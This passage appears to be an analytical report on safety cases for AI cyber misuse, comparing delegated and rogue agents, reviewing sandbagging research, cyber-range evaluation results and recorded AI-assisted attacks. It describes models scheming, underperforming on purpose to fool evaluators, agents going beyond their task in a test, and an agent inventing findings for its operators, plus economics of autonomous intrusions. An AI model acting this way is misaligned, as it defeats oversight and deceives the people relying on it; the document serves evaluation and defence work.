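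An operator who would rather not help the agent can retry instead. Five independent attempts at 19% give about a 65% chance that at least one succeeds, which is better than one corrected attempt. If the agent can resume from its last good step, errors hardly compound unless one is irreversible or reveals the attack.

The independence assumption is doubtful here too. Zhao shows that Hamilton's result doesn't have to mean that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. Some tasks are harder than others of the same length, so the long tasks that agents finish may be the easy ones. A mixture of tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, produces the same curve. In an older release of METR's data, Zhao finds signs that the failure rate of five frontier models rises within a task. That finding depends on assumptions that can't be checked against the data, and the result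 in the newer release depends on how METR obtained its human times.

A case from Wiz Research and Irregular shows how much one human intervention can help. While investigating a real security incident, they gave an agent a few leads from an initial search. The agent worked on them for about an hour and found nothing. A person who started with a broader search found the cause in about five minutes.

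So the third premise needs rewording to refer to the agent's performance with the help an operator would realistically give, which may be a little more than none. Evaluators should test the agent with no help and again with occasional corrections, to see how quickly success rises with help.

An operation cannot succeed more often than its hardest essential step, so a developer can argue inability from a short test if the model reliably fails a step that the attacker can't avoid, buy or do in person. The separate exercises in the template by Goemans and colleagues may be enough for a model this weak. Once a model passes them, the developer needs evidence about the whole operation.

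### What carries over from misalignment assessments

People who worry about AI systems with aims of their own have already built inability arguments around this kind of evidence. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, define scheming as the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend. They break the risk into three factors:

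*P(unacceptable outcome from scheming) = P(system can scheme) × P(it will scheme, if it can) × P(it causes the outcome, if it schemes)*

A "scheming inability" argument is that the first factor is low because the system lacks the kind of awareness and strategic reasoning that Shah and colleagues proposed checking for. A "harm inability" argument is that the last factor is low because the system would fail to cause the harm even if it tried and nobody tried to stop it.

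Showing that a model cannot scheme does not rule out delegated misuse, because the operator supplies the goal. Balesni and colleagues leave misuse out of their report, but they recognise that a malicious person might fine-tune a model to carry out a plan it could not have devised. They think comprehensive safety cases should cover models that do harm without being able to scheme.

The harm inability argument carries over to scheming agents almost unchanged. In one worked example, an AI company wants to use an agent that can do six-to-eight-hour tasks to prepare training data for other models, but the agent might secretly corrupt the data to divert money. To find out whether it could, the evaluators simulate the deployment and instruct the agent to carry out the attack. It succeeds about half the time, so the harm inability argument fails. Although the threat is a scheming agent, the evaluators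 test its ability by acting as the operator and delegating the harmful goal to it.

The borrowing has in fact gone both ways. Balesni and colleagues note that existing tests for dangerous capabilities, including those for cyberattack and autonomy, often came from concerns about misuse, and they recommend them for cases about scheming. Delegation gives developers a reason to bring the tests of autonomy back into the misuse case, and to leave out those that only matter for an agent with its own agenda:

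| Ability | Agent with a malicious operator | Rogue agent |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing long tasks | Needs it | Needs it |
| Recovering from errors | Needs it, though the operator can correct some errors | Needs it |
| Working in unfamiliar systems | Needs it, though the operator can supply information | Needs it |
| Persisting when an approach fails | Needs it, though the operator can restart the agent | Needs it |
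| Forming a harmful goal | The operator supplies the goal | Needs it |
| Hiding from its developer | Does not need it once safeguards are gone | Usually needs it |
| Getting money, accounts and computing power | The operator supplies them | Needs to get them, or to divert those of its deployment |

An agent given a harmful goal by a person and a rogue agent may both have to hide from the victim's defenders, but only the rogue agent has a reason to hide its aims from the people who built it.

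### Comparing a delegated agent with a rogue one

Balesni and colleagues do not compare the two kinds of agent, so the inferences here are based on the table, not on their findings.

A model that fails a test designed for rogue agents might still succeed under delegation. Such a test may require the agent to earn money, open accounts or rent computing power, and the agent may fail at those steps. An operator with a credit card removes the need for the agent to do any of them. Balesni and colleagues already consider it hard to argue that a nearly autonomous system is safe because it lacks some resource, since it might acquire the resource without anyone intending it to. The argument is even harder to make when a malicious operator wants the system to have that resource.

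The reverse inference is much stronger. Suppose evaluators give an agent a harmful goal and all the money, accounts, tools, computing power and time it could use, and it still fails by a wide margin. A rogue agent built on the same model would probably fail to cause the same harm from outside, since it would start with less. Unlike Shah and colleagues' inference from a skilled human with the model to the model alone, this one doesn't depend on a human using the model well, because the same agent does the work in both cases.

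It has two important exceptions. First, a rogue agent may have inside access that no outside attacker could supply. Balesni and colleagues list several dangers of this kind that misuse tests do not usually cover, including sabotaging a developer's AI systems and safety research. Second, the agent may have hidden its ability during the test.

In practice, extra help can make an agent do worse, as when the leads in the incident investigation narrowed its search. Evaluators who want an upper bound on what an agent can do should therefore vary the instructions as well as what they give the agent.

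Developers who write separate cases for misuse and misalignment could easily leave evidence about autonomy in the wrong one. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) sketches a safety case for a coding agent and first divides harms by whether they involve human malice. It leaves the malicious branch to a separate misuse case and assigns scenarios with several causes to the branch that matches the dominant cause. According to the paper, nobody has tested this rule against "hybrid pathways". A delegated attack would presumably go to the misuse case, which would then need its own evidence about autonomy, even if all the relevant tests were in the misalignment case.

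### Why sandbagging matters for misuse

Misuse cases may also need a kind of evidence used in misalignment cases, that the model did not sandbag in its tests. Goemans and colleagues understandably thought this less relevant to misuse, since the adversary in a misuse case is a person, who cannot influence how the model behaves in the developer's tests.

Redwood Research distinguishes two kinds of elicitation. "Human-bounding" elicitation sets an upper bound on what a person could get out of a model by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning it. "Generalization-bounding" elicitation sets an upper bound on what the model might do because something in real use triggers behaviour that the tests never brought out. Misuse seems to require only the human-bounding kind, which for a fixed deployment means comparing the red team's labour and skill with the attacker's.

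But that comparison assumes the model performs equally well for the red team and the attacker. If it deliberately underperforms only for the red team, 100 experts can see less of its ability than one amateur does.

Evaluators can miss a dangerous ability even when the model isn't scheming. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that developers could cause this by accident. A developer might try to erase a dangerous skill but only suppress it. Or it might train a model not to refuse harmful tasks, for testing, and get one that accepts them but quietly does them badly. Someone could also deliberately train a model to defeat the evaluations. In any of these cases, a later user might draw out an ability that the evaluators had recorded as absent.

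Methods for eliciting a model's suppressed abilities are improving. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) found that disabling certain attention heads, components that relate one part of a text to another, brought out more of these abilities. Its findings also improved existing elicitation methods. Anyone who holds a model's weights can use such advances even after the developer has finished testing.

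Models are also becoming able to hide their ability when someone pushes them to. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in adversarial tests, GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable broadly deployed model, could strategically underperform in evaluations without being detected.

### Whether fine-tuning and safety margins are enough

A developer might reply that it doesn't need to know whether a model is sandbagging, because fine-tuning will bring out the ability either way. The best evidence for this comes from Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to underperform on certain tests unless their input contained a password. A blue team had to identify those two. It classified only one of the five models correctly without training them, and only two when it could train them.

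Yet training on a single correct demonstration of the task restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. The blue team did badly because training sometimes improved the honest models too, which made them look like they were sandbagging. This is a serious problem for detecting sandbagging, but it matters little for an inability argument, which depends only on how well the model can perform. If training improves an honest model, an attacker who can fine-tune it could get the same improvement.

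*The elicitation game* supports the same conclusion. Prompting was enough to recover hidden abilities on multiple-choice questions, but on a programming task only fine-tuning worked on the most resistant model. *The “no sandbagging on checkable tasks” hypothesis* conjectures more generally that models cannot hold back on tasks where people can check the results, though its author was "pretty unsure" whether this is true. If it is, it should help evaluators test for cyberattack ability, since they can usually tell whether the agent got in.

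It isn't clear that any of this extends to long delegated operations. Taylor and colleagues used tasks with clear correct answers, and they warn that capabilities may be easier to elicit from models with passwords than from ones that sandbag for reasons of their own. Training on demonstrations of the task in question removed the sandbagging, but training on demonstrations of other tasks or against refusals did not. The demonstrations also came from a stronger model, which the developer of the strongest model doesn't have. That developer would need people to demonstrate an attack, which might take them days.

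Human demonstrations may also leave out the methods that suit a model best. Redwood Research notes that on one set of research tasks, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as people did. Another problem, according to Balesni and colleagues, is that in tasks with many steps, an agent's own earlier actions make its situation less and less like the demonstrations. They consider it an open question whether an advanced model could detect the difference and go back to underperforming.

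Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations, but a model could hide its ability by never trying the strategies that work. Redwood Research thinks that people could often deal with this by suggesting a strategy and checking that the model follows it. Balesni and colleagues propose testing a series of models at regular steps in general ability and investigating any unexpected drop or plateau in a dangerous skill.

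A safety margin can cover what evaluators miss if their errors are small, but over a long operation small errors on each step may compound into one too large for the margin. In the 32-step example, an evaluator who measured 95% success per step when the true figure was 97.5% would estimate a 19% chance of completing the whole operation, when the true chance was 44%. A developer who sets the margin from short exercises therefore needs a much wider one than the score on each exercise suggests, or else has to test the whole operation.

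## Whether models can carry out a cyberattack from a goal alone

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy by which the company rates its models' most dangerous capabilities, makes delegation part of its definition of a dangerous model. The framework has two levels for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A model is Critical if, with suitable tools, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new strategies for entire attacks on hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal". A hardened target is one whose owner has closed off the easy ways in and added protections.

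The High level also has two alternatives. In one, the model automates entire operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, which is already a kind of delegation. The Critical level requires a harder target, a new strategy and less instruction.

When OpenAI published this version of the framework in April 2025, it still relied on an inability argument. It said that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe cybersecurity risks, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. By February 2026, OpenAI was treating a new model as High. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in a model it was still developing. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that model, GPT-6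 Astra, the first to reach Critical.

### Finding and exploiting unknown flaws

Part of the evidence comes from ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, which runs web page code in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the agent receives the source code, a short description, the fix and some standard tools. It then has to build a working exploit, a program that uses the flaw to take control. It earns partial credit for progress and full credit if any of five attempts succeeds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 100%.

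OpenAI suspects that this score is inflated because Astra's training data included old flaws. On one task, Astra could not build an exploit from the flaw it was given, so it broke in using a different one it recalled. Either method would serve an attacker, but defenders have had time to fix a flaw that the model remembers from training.

OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a secondary account, reports scores of 39.0% for Astra and 11.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The fall from 100% to 39% may overstate the effect of memory, because OpenAI describes the newer results by how often the model gained full control and doesn't mention partial credit. During this test, Astra also found and used two previously unreported flaws, known as "zero-days".

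In both sets, the agent starts with a known flaw, so they cover one stage of an attack. The expert-led assessments are much closer to delegation. A researcher working with an agent normally points it at promising parts of the target, contributes ideas and steers it away from dead ends. OpenAI barred its experts from doing any of this, and they only supervised for safety and checked the results. Astra received an objective, the target's source code, common research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents (copies of itself to which it could assign parts of the problem).

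In the browser test, Astra took 29 hours to find several unknown flaws and combine them into an exploit that escaped the browser's sandbox, the barrier that separates web pages from the rest of the computer. The experts then realised that the test build lacked some of the released product's protections and asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In the operating-system test, Astra went from an ordinary user's privileges to full control within 12 hours.

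Humans gave only an initial goal and one follow-up instruction for the browser exploit. That is strong evidence of autonomy over a day or more of difficult work. It is weaker evidence for the word "many" in the first condition, since OpenAI describes only two targets in any detail. To turn an exploit into an attack, a person or an agent still has to choose a victim, deliver the exploit, and use the access to do harm.

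### Evidence on the second condition

Astra needed to meet only one of the two conditions, and OpenAI does not specify which it met. In its plain-language summary, OpenAI says Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance, which follows the first condition. Most of the published evidence also concerns that condition.

The system card's main evidence on the second comes from an outside evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. It includes ten long scenarios in which an agent has to plan an entire attack, adapt as it goes, and recover when a step fails. Astra's average success rate was 59%, against 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once. An operator who can retry would care more about the number of scenarios completed than about the average success rate. But Irregular describes the scenarios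 as long and multi-stage, which does not mean that they involved a hardened target or required a new strategy.

Irregular also gave both models 226 challenges on real, current software and hardware, with no planted flaws or prepared route. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34. Neither solved any of the seven in the hardest class, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

That last result only weakly supports an inability argument. If Astra's true chance of solving each of the seven hardest challenges were 35%, it would still fail all of them about one time in twenty (0.65⁷ ≈ 0.05). The difficulty classes are also only predictions, and Astra did better on the "Hard" challenges (39%) than on the "Medium" ones (30%). OpenAI's experts also watched Astra defeat a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. However, the set-ups differed, since Irregular's agents had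 no access to the public internet, and the two companies may define "hardened" differently.

On Irregular's short exercises in evasion, Astra succeeded 52% of the time and Sol 51%. Astra's advantage thus seems to lie in breaking in, and much less in going unnoticed, which an attacker needs to do when someone is watching the network.

### The Last Ones

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on entire attacks using cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. Its best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from a first look around to control of the whole network. The network has about 20 machines in four sections. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

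According to The Decoder, the agent starts with no passwords or other credentials and has to find weaknesses, steal credentials and move from machine to machine. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* adds that the evaluators explicitly directed the model to attack and gave it access to the network.

OpenAI has described the instructions for a similar AISI test in July 2026. AISI told the agents to act as security experts in a capture-the-flag exercise, break into three connected environments, and retrieve a final flag. It also named the networks they could attack and several systems they had to leave alone. On Saito and colleagues' scale, such a prompt specifies the target and leaves the method to the agent.

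| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 (average 16 of 32 steps) |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 (average 22 steps) |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |

Cooling Tower is a second range that simulates an industrial control system. The first version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview could not complete it and got stuck in the office part of the network before it reached the industrial equipment.

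With only ten attempts per version, the rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.37 on Fisher's exact test), though the later version's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gave an earlier count of two in ten for GPT-5.5.

Step counts are more useful than pass-or-fail results for judging a safety margin. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished the range, so it would have failed a pass-or-fail test, but it completed half the steps on average. AISI dates that model to February 2026, and by April Mythos Preview had completed the range. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten attempts, three of which reached all 32, so the seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18. A human operator might have turned some of those failures into successes by getting the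 agent past one or two sticking points, but AISI did not test this.

AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the cap, so an attacker willing to spend more time and money should get better results.

In other respects the range is easier than a real network. It has no defensive software and no defenders who respond to the attack, and an agent is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had gained access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

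Weaker models stall much earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested two models whose weights anyone can download. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading model for cyber tasks even when it came out. GLM-5.2 was four months behind the best models on short, separate exercises and nearly seven months behind on the ranges. AISI treats the range result as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. Still, the larger gap there is what one would expect if doing the steps and sustaining the operation are partly separate abilities. AISI cannot tell from the results which of the two GLM-5.2 lacked when it stalled.

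### How quickly the horizons are growing

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports 80% time horizons for cyber tasks, such as 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI has timed people on over a third of the tasks and relies on experts' estimates of how long the rest would take.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, which is almost threefold growth in a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin, and AISI could not say whether they marked a new, faster trend or a single jump. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate study by Lyptus Research that put the doubling time since 2024 at 5.7 months. Lyptus also estimated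 that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded half the time on tasks that take an expert about three hours.

These figures are better evidence of a trend than of an upper limit on what models can do. AISI's set has only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest taking 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so evaluators cannot tell from this result how it would do on a 40-hour task. Attackers also have no reason to observe AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, which AISI sets because the strongest models otherwise succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon.

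METR's time horizons, which mostly concern software work, have grown at a similar pace. AISI calculates from METR's results that the 80% horizon has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. METR put the 50% horizon at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. For the strongest models, both organisations can therefore give only a lower bound on the horizon, not the upper bound that an inability argument requires.

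### Zero Energy, a hardened range with no planted route

AISI responded by building harder ranges. In August 2026 it reported that agents had gone beyond their task during one of its cyber tests, and it paused its riskiest tests as a result. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume under tighter internet controls. On 1 December, its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gave the results from AISI's hardest range so far.

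Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its network has three separately managed parts and ordinary corporate protections, including encrypted or signed internal traffic and software that looks for intrusions on each machine. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The builders planted no attack route in Zero Energy, whereas in The Last Ones they had arranged a chain of weaknesses for the agent to find.

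Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI gave the agents only a goal, which was to gain administrative control of the research part of the network. GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer model than GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts that ran to completion. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that an unrelated fault cut short one other attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

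GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

Zero Energy is the closest published test of OpenAI's second condition. The target was hardened, no human helped, and the agents did more than apply known methods. AISI observed them forming hypotheses, designing experiments, and building or repairing their own tools, behaviours it had not seen on its earlier ranges. The test does not fully match the condition because the goal was narrow and technical. The agents had to recover one particular administrator's credential, whereas a criminal might say only "steal this company's research".

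Among the many limitations AISI lists is that it had switched off the models' safeguards. This matters for judging what a customer can do with the public product, but not for an inability argument, which concerns what models can do without safeguards.

A more serious problem is that a misconfigured router let the agents reach protected internal services without first breaking through the outer machines. They still had no credentials, but AISI accepts that they effectively started inside the network. The result therefore doesn't show that the models could have broken in from the internet. AISI plans to test starting from outside and inside the network separately in the next version.

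The network was also small and had no cloud services or real users. AISI had turned off one family of Windows protections for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest security updates. Most importantly, the automated protection ran, but no human or AI defender investigated its alerts or shut the intruder out. A run of 15 or 40 hours would give a competent security team a lot of time to notice.

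Some conditions made the test harder than a real attack. The agents had no internet access, whereas a real attacker's agent could look up documentation or download tools. AISI also points out that better scaffolding, larger budgets or a human steering the agent might improve the results.

The model succeeded in all twelve attempts, but they were all on the same network. This is good evidence that it would succeed there again, but much weaker evidence of what share of other hardened networks it could take over, because an agent's results on the same task tend to repeat. AISI would need a dozen different networks to estimate that share, and it has only one of this difficulty.

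### Which inability claims have ended

Nobody can now argue that GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra is too weak to take over a hardened company network by itself once it is inside. Success on even one network refutes that general claim. The attacker need not be sophisticated. Goemans and colleagues gave the non-expert in their template up to $1,000 and several weeks, and a median run on Zero Energy would fit within both limits. That person would still have to get a model without working safeguards, set it up, and gain initial access to the network.

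Help Net Security notes that AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. AISI did not need that measurement to show whether models can carry out a cyberattack from a goal alone, because the agents did the whole job themselves.

The first condition for Critical also rules out some claims about Astra's skill, such as the claim that it cannot find serious unknown flaws in widely used software without an expert's direction. OpenAI's and Irregular's tests both produced counterexamples. A developer might still claim that such a model cannot find these flaws in most hardened systems without that direction, and the evidence is mixed.

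The inability argument that no longer holds for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 is narrower. They can carry out a long attack on a small, weakly defended network after someone has gained access, though less reliably than Astra does on a harder one. Their success on short tasks also undermines the claim that a non-expert using them could not reach an apprentice's level, which a developer using the template by Goemans and colleagues has to establish. In AISI's first tests, Mythos Preview, working alone, solved 73% of the tasks that AISI rates as expert-level. With an agent this strong, the non-expert in the template would very probably reach the apprentice's level.

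GPT-5.6 Sol is the most instructive case because an inability argument about it could still succeed or fail. Its failure on Zero Energy supports the claim that an operator who can't give Sol useful help couldn't use it to take over a similar network. But Sol completed six of Irregular's ten long scenarios at least once, so the claim can't extend to long attacks in general. A skilled operator who corrects Sol's mistakes might also get much further than Sol does alone, and no published test has measured this on Zero Energy. To settle the question, a developer would need results with human help, evidence from fine-tuning, and some measure of how close Sol came.

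The tests neither refute nor support the claim that models are unable to attack targets with an active security team. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre cautions that the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable team. That is a fair warning against alarm, but a developer making an inability argument needs evidence that the model could not. Astra's 52% on short evasion exercises suggests a weakness but falls far short of proving one. The tests also leave open whether models could cause catastrophe on the scale that OpenAI calls severe, because every test stopped once the agent had control of a system or had retrieved its flag, and none measured what it could have destroyed from there.

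Claims of inability are best supported for weaker models. Neither GLM-5.2 nor DeepSeek V4-Pro came near the end of The Last Ones, so both are far from being able to take over a hardened network unaided. However, AISI made no special effort to draw out their full ability, and anyone with the weights can train them further. An attacker can also afford many failures, since AISI puts a full-length run at about $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, against roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.6. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports AISI's view that open-weight models may reach abilities comparable to Astra's in 2027.

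## How much human operators still do in recorded attacks

Outside controlled tests, attackers decide how much help to give an agent, and since late 2025 investigators have described attacks at almost every degree of delegation. In most of them, people did more of the work than the headlines suggested. The clearest exception is a campaign against online shops in autumn 2026, in which a hacker wrote a few lines of instructions and agents reportedly broke into the websites of more than a hundred companies.

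The cases are easiest to compare by what the human operator supplied, what the agent decided, what resulted from the attack, and how good the evidence is. All of them had a malicious operator, unlike the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test.

### Operators who approve or coordinate the work

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its AI model, Claude, and traced it to a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the campaign targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that AI did 80–90% of the work, a figure repeated in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

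People chose the targets and built the framework that ran Claude as an attacker. They also decided when the agent could move from reconnaissance to breaking in, whether it could use stolen credentials to go further, and which data to keep. In a shorter announcement, Anthropic said people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. Between those decisions the agent worked alone, and at its peak it sent several requests a second.

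Anthropic based the 80–90% figure on the pace and volume of that activity, so it measures labour, not how much the attack depended on human decisions. Spies have good reasons to want final approval before breaking into a foreign government agency, however capable their AI agent is.

The operators had to check Claude's results because it often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. For example, it claimed to have credentials that did not work, and it presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic considered this need for checking an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The company confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions.

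A year later, a single hacker was running a more elaborate system. Cybernews' *Single hacker uses 12 AI agents to launch global cyberattacks* describes a campaign that the security firm Acronis named BOSSAI. It targeted hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. Some of the 12 agents wrote code, some scanned websites and others carried out the attacks. The agents did not interact with one another, so the operator still had to coordinate their work.

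Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) reports that the operator assigned tasks and followed the agents' progress through two chat apps. Several of the tools ran without requiring approval. The agents could therefore choose their own steps within a task, while the operator chose the tasks and how they fitted together.

BOSSAI's agents collected about 206,800 residential phone records in Mexico and took case records from the emergency dispatch system in Taipei. In Thailand, they identified 489 targets at 45 universities and took data from three of those universities. "Hundreds of organisations" thus refers to the hacker's targets, of which far fewer were confirmed as breached.

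Other attackers direct the agent even more closely. A Reuters investigation of the extortion group Aur0ra (Daily Maverick, 2026) draws on logs in which a hacker gave terse commands to the AI agent in Cursor, a programming tool, and got technical advice in return. In ITPro's *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities*, the security firm Bitdefender describes an attack on British schools in which a person seems to have picked the objectives while an agent did the repetitive work and retried whatever failed. Bitdefender had no logs of the agent and inferred its use from the style of the commands, mistakes typical of a language model, and a complete rewrite that appeared faster than a person could have typed it.

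### An agent that takes over after the break-in

Ransomware encrypts a victim's data so that the attacker can demand money to restore it. In July 2026 the security firm Sysdig reported what it called the first case of an AI agent managing this kind of extortion. Sysdig calls the attacker JadePuffer. CyberScoop reports that the attack progressed from reconnaissance to credential theft, encryption, destruction and a ransom note.

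CyberScoop also notes that the agent did not carry out every step. According to Codekeeper's summary of the CyberScoop story, a person set up the servers, picked the victim, and supplied administrator credentials from an earlier break-in. The agent then ran more than 600 pieces of attack code and corrected one of its own errors in 31 seconds. A single correction is weak evidence, but it is relevant because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had given failure to recover from simple errors as one reason autonomous attacks were rare.

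Another security firm, Expel, was less impressed. *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026) points out that a person still directed the model, apparently without much skill. The attacker gave no bitcoin address for the ransom and could not have restored the data anyway, having stored no decryption keys.

The attack had no realistic chance of making money, but it was arguably more damaging than ordinary ransomware because the victim could not buy the data back. Judging the agent by whether its operator got paid would therefore underestimate the harm it could do.

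### One short instruction and 1,200 websites

The campaign against online shops came much closer to full delegation. The Business Times published Reuters' account of it as *AI agents targeted 1,200 websites and compromised more than 100*. Snorre Fagerland, principal threat researcher at the security company NorForge, was looking for exposed copies of Cairn, an open-source platform that has AI agents work together on a problem. Starting around 2 October 2026, he found about two dozen copies being used for malicious activity, and he could watch the operators' agents at work.

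The most prolific operator, a Chinese speaker, started on 25 September with shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. The instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long and outlined the operator's preferred tactics. On the scale by Saito and colleagues, this counts as giving the agents a scope to work within, plus some guidance on method. It isn't clear who picked the individual shops.

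The agents decided nearly everything else. In one case they found no weakness in a large company's public application, so they searched for other systems connected with the company and found one with a subtle flaw. After hours of trial and error, they reported that they had exploited it. These agents had to find their own way in, whereas JadePuffer's agent started with credentials that a person had stolen.

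By mid-October they had tried more than 1,200 sites and, by Fagerland's account, broken into those of more than 100 companies. He estimated that this had used about $5,000 worth of tokens:

| Measure | Approximate figure |
|---|---|
| Model cost per site tried | $4 |
| Sites breached, as a share of those tried | 8% |
| Model cost per breach | $50 |
| Running time of a successful attack | 23 hours |

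The first two figures follow from the totals. They also fit the averages in NorForge's report, which the Russian-language *ИИ-агенты взломали более 100 сайтов компаний* (2026) quotes. The average cost was about $5 per task, including failed and abandoned tasks, and the success rate was about 10% across the groups NorForge studied, although those groups had different aims. Dividing $5 by 10% again gives $50 per success. None of these figures includes servers or the operator's own time.

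Delegation made it possible to fit about 96 days of nonstop work into roughly three weeks. The hundred successful attacks took 23 hours each, or 2,300 hours in total, and the agents also failed at some 1,100 other sites during those three weeks.

The count of breaches is less certain than the cost. It seems to rest largely on Cairn's own data, and Claude's behaviour in the GTG-1002 campaign is a reason to doubt an agent's claims of success. But Reuters independently reviewed the activity, identified victims, and asked them about it. The household appliance company SharkNinja confirmed that a separate product-support site had been hacked. Deere, which makes farm equipment, said it had taken remedial action, and two smaller businesses acknowledged that the hacker had compromised them. The engine maker Cummins was still investigating a report about a supplier's site. Even if a quarter of the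 claimed breaches were false, each real one would have cost about $67 instead of $50, so such attacks would still be cheap.

Their severity is less clear. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took, if any, and Deere saw no sign of access to sensitive information. Fagerland thought the hacker wanted a foothold in the shops and their payment systems for later use. Fifty dollars therefore bought access to a website, which could be worth a great deal or nothing. Nothing in the campaign resembles the catastrophes that most inability arguments are about.

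The agents apparently ran on a cheap model. One component in Cairn's data was labelled with both Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and Fagerland supposes that the operator ran the DeepSeek model inside the Anthropic software. A related model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, fell far short of completing AISI's simulated company network. The two results are compatible because AISI's range requires the agent to take over one whole network, while this operator needed only a first foothold in any of 1,200 places. A developer could therefore be right that a model cannot take over a company's network but wrong to infer that it cannot help one person break into a hundred websites.

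A large number of victims doesn't prove that agents worked alone. In August 2026, an attacker compromised at least 440 installations of the print-management software PaperCut, according to GreyNoise, which investigated the campaign. The attacker first developed the attack on a private copy of the software and compiled lists of targets, then sent hundreds of agents against them. PaperCut's users suffered more breaches than the online shops, although the agents probably had less to work out for themselves.

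### Agents that operators set up to run alone

Investigators have also found several agents whose operators had removed almost all human approval, but the evidence that these agents did much harm by themselves is weaker.

Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese hacker who ran a DeepSeek model through Hermes Agent, a program that lets a model act on a computer. The agent researched software flaws and switched to more valuable ones based on what it found. It also started a file server in its home directory, which exposed the whole operation to the investigators.

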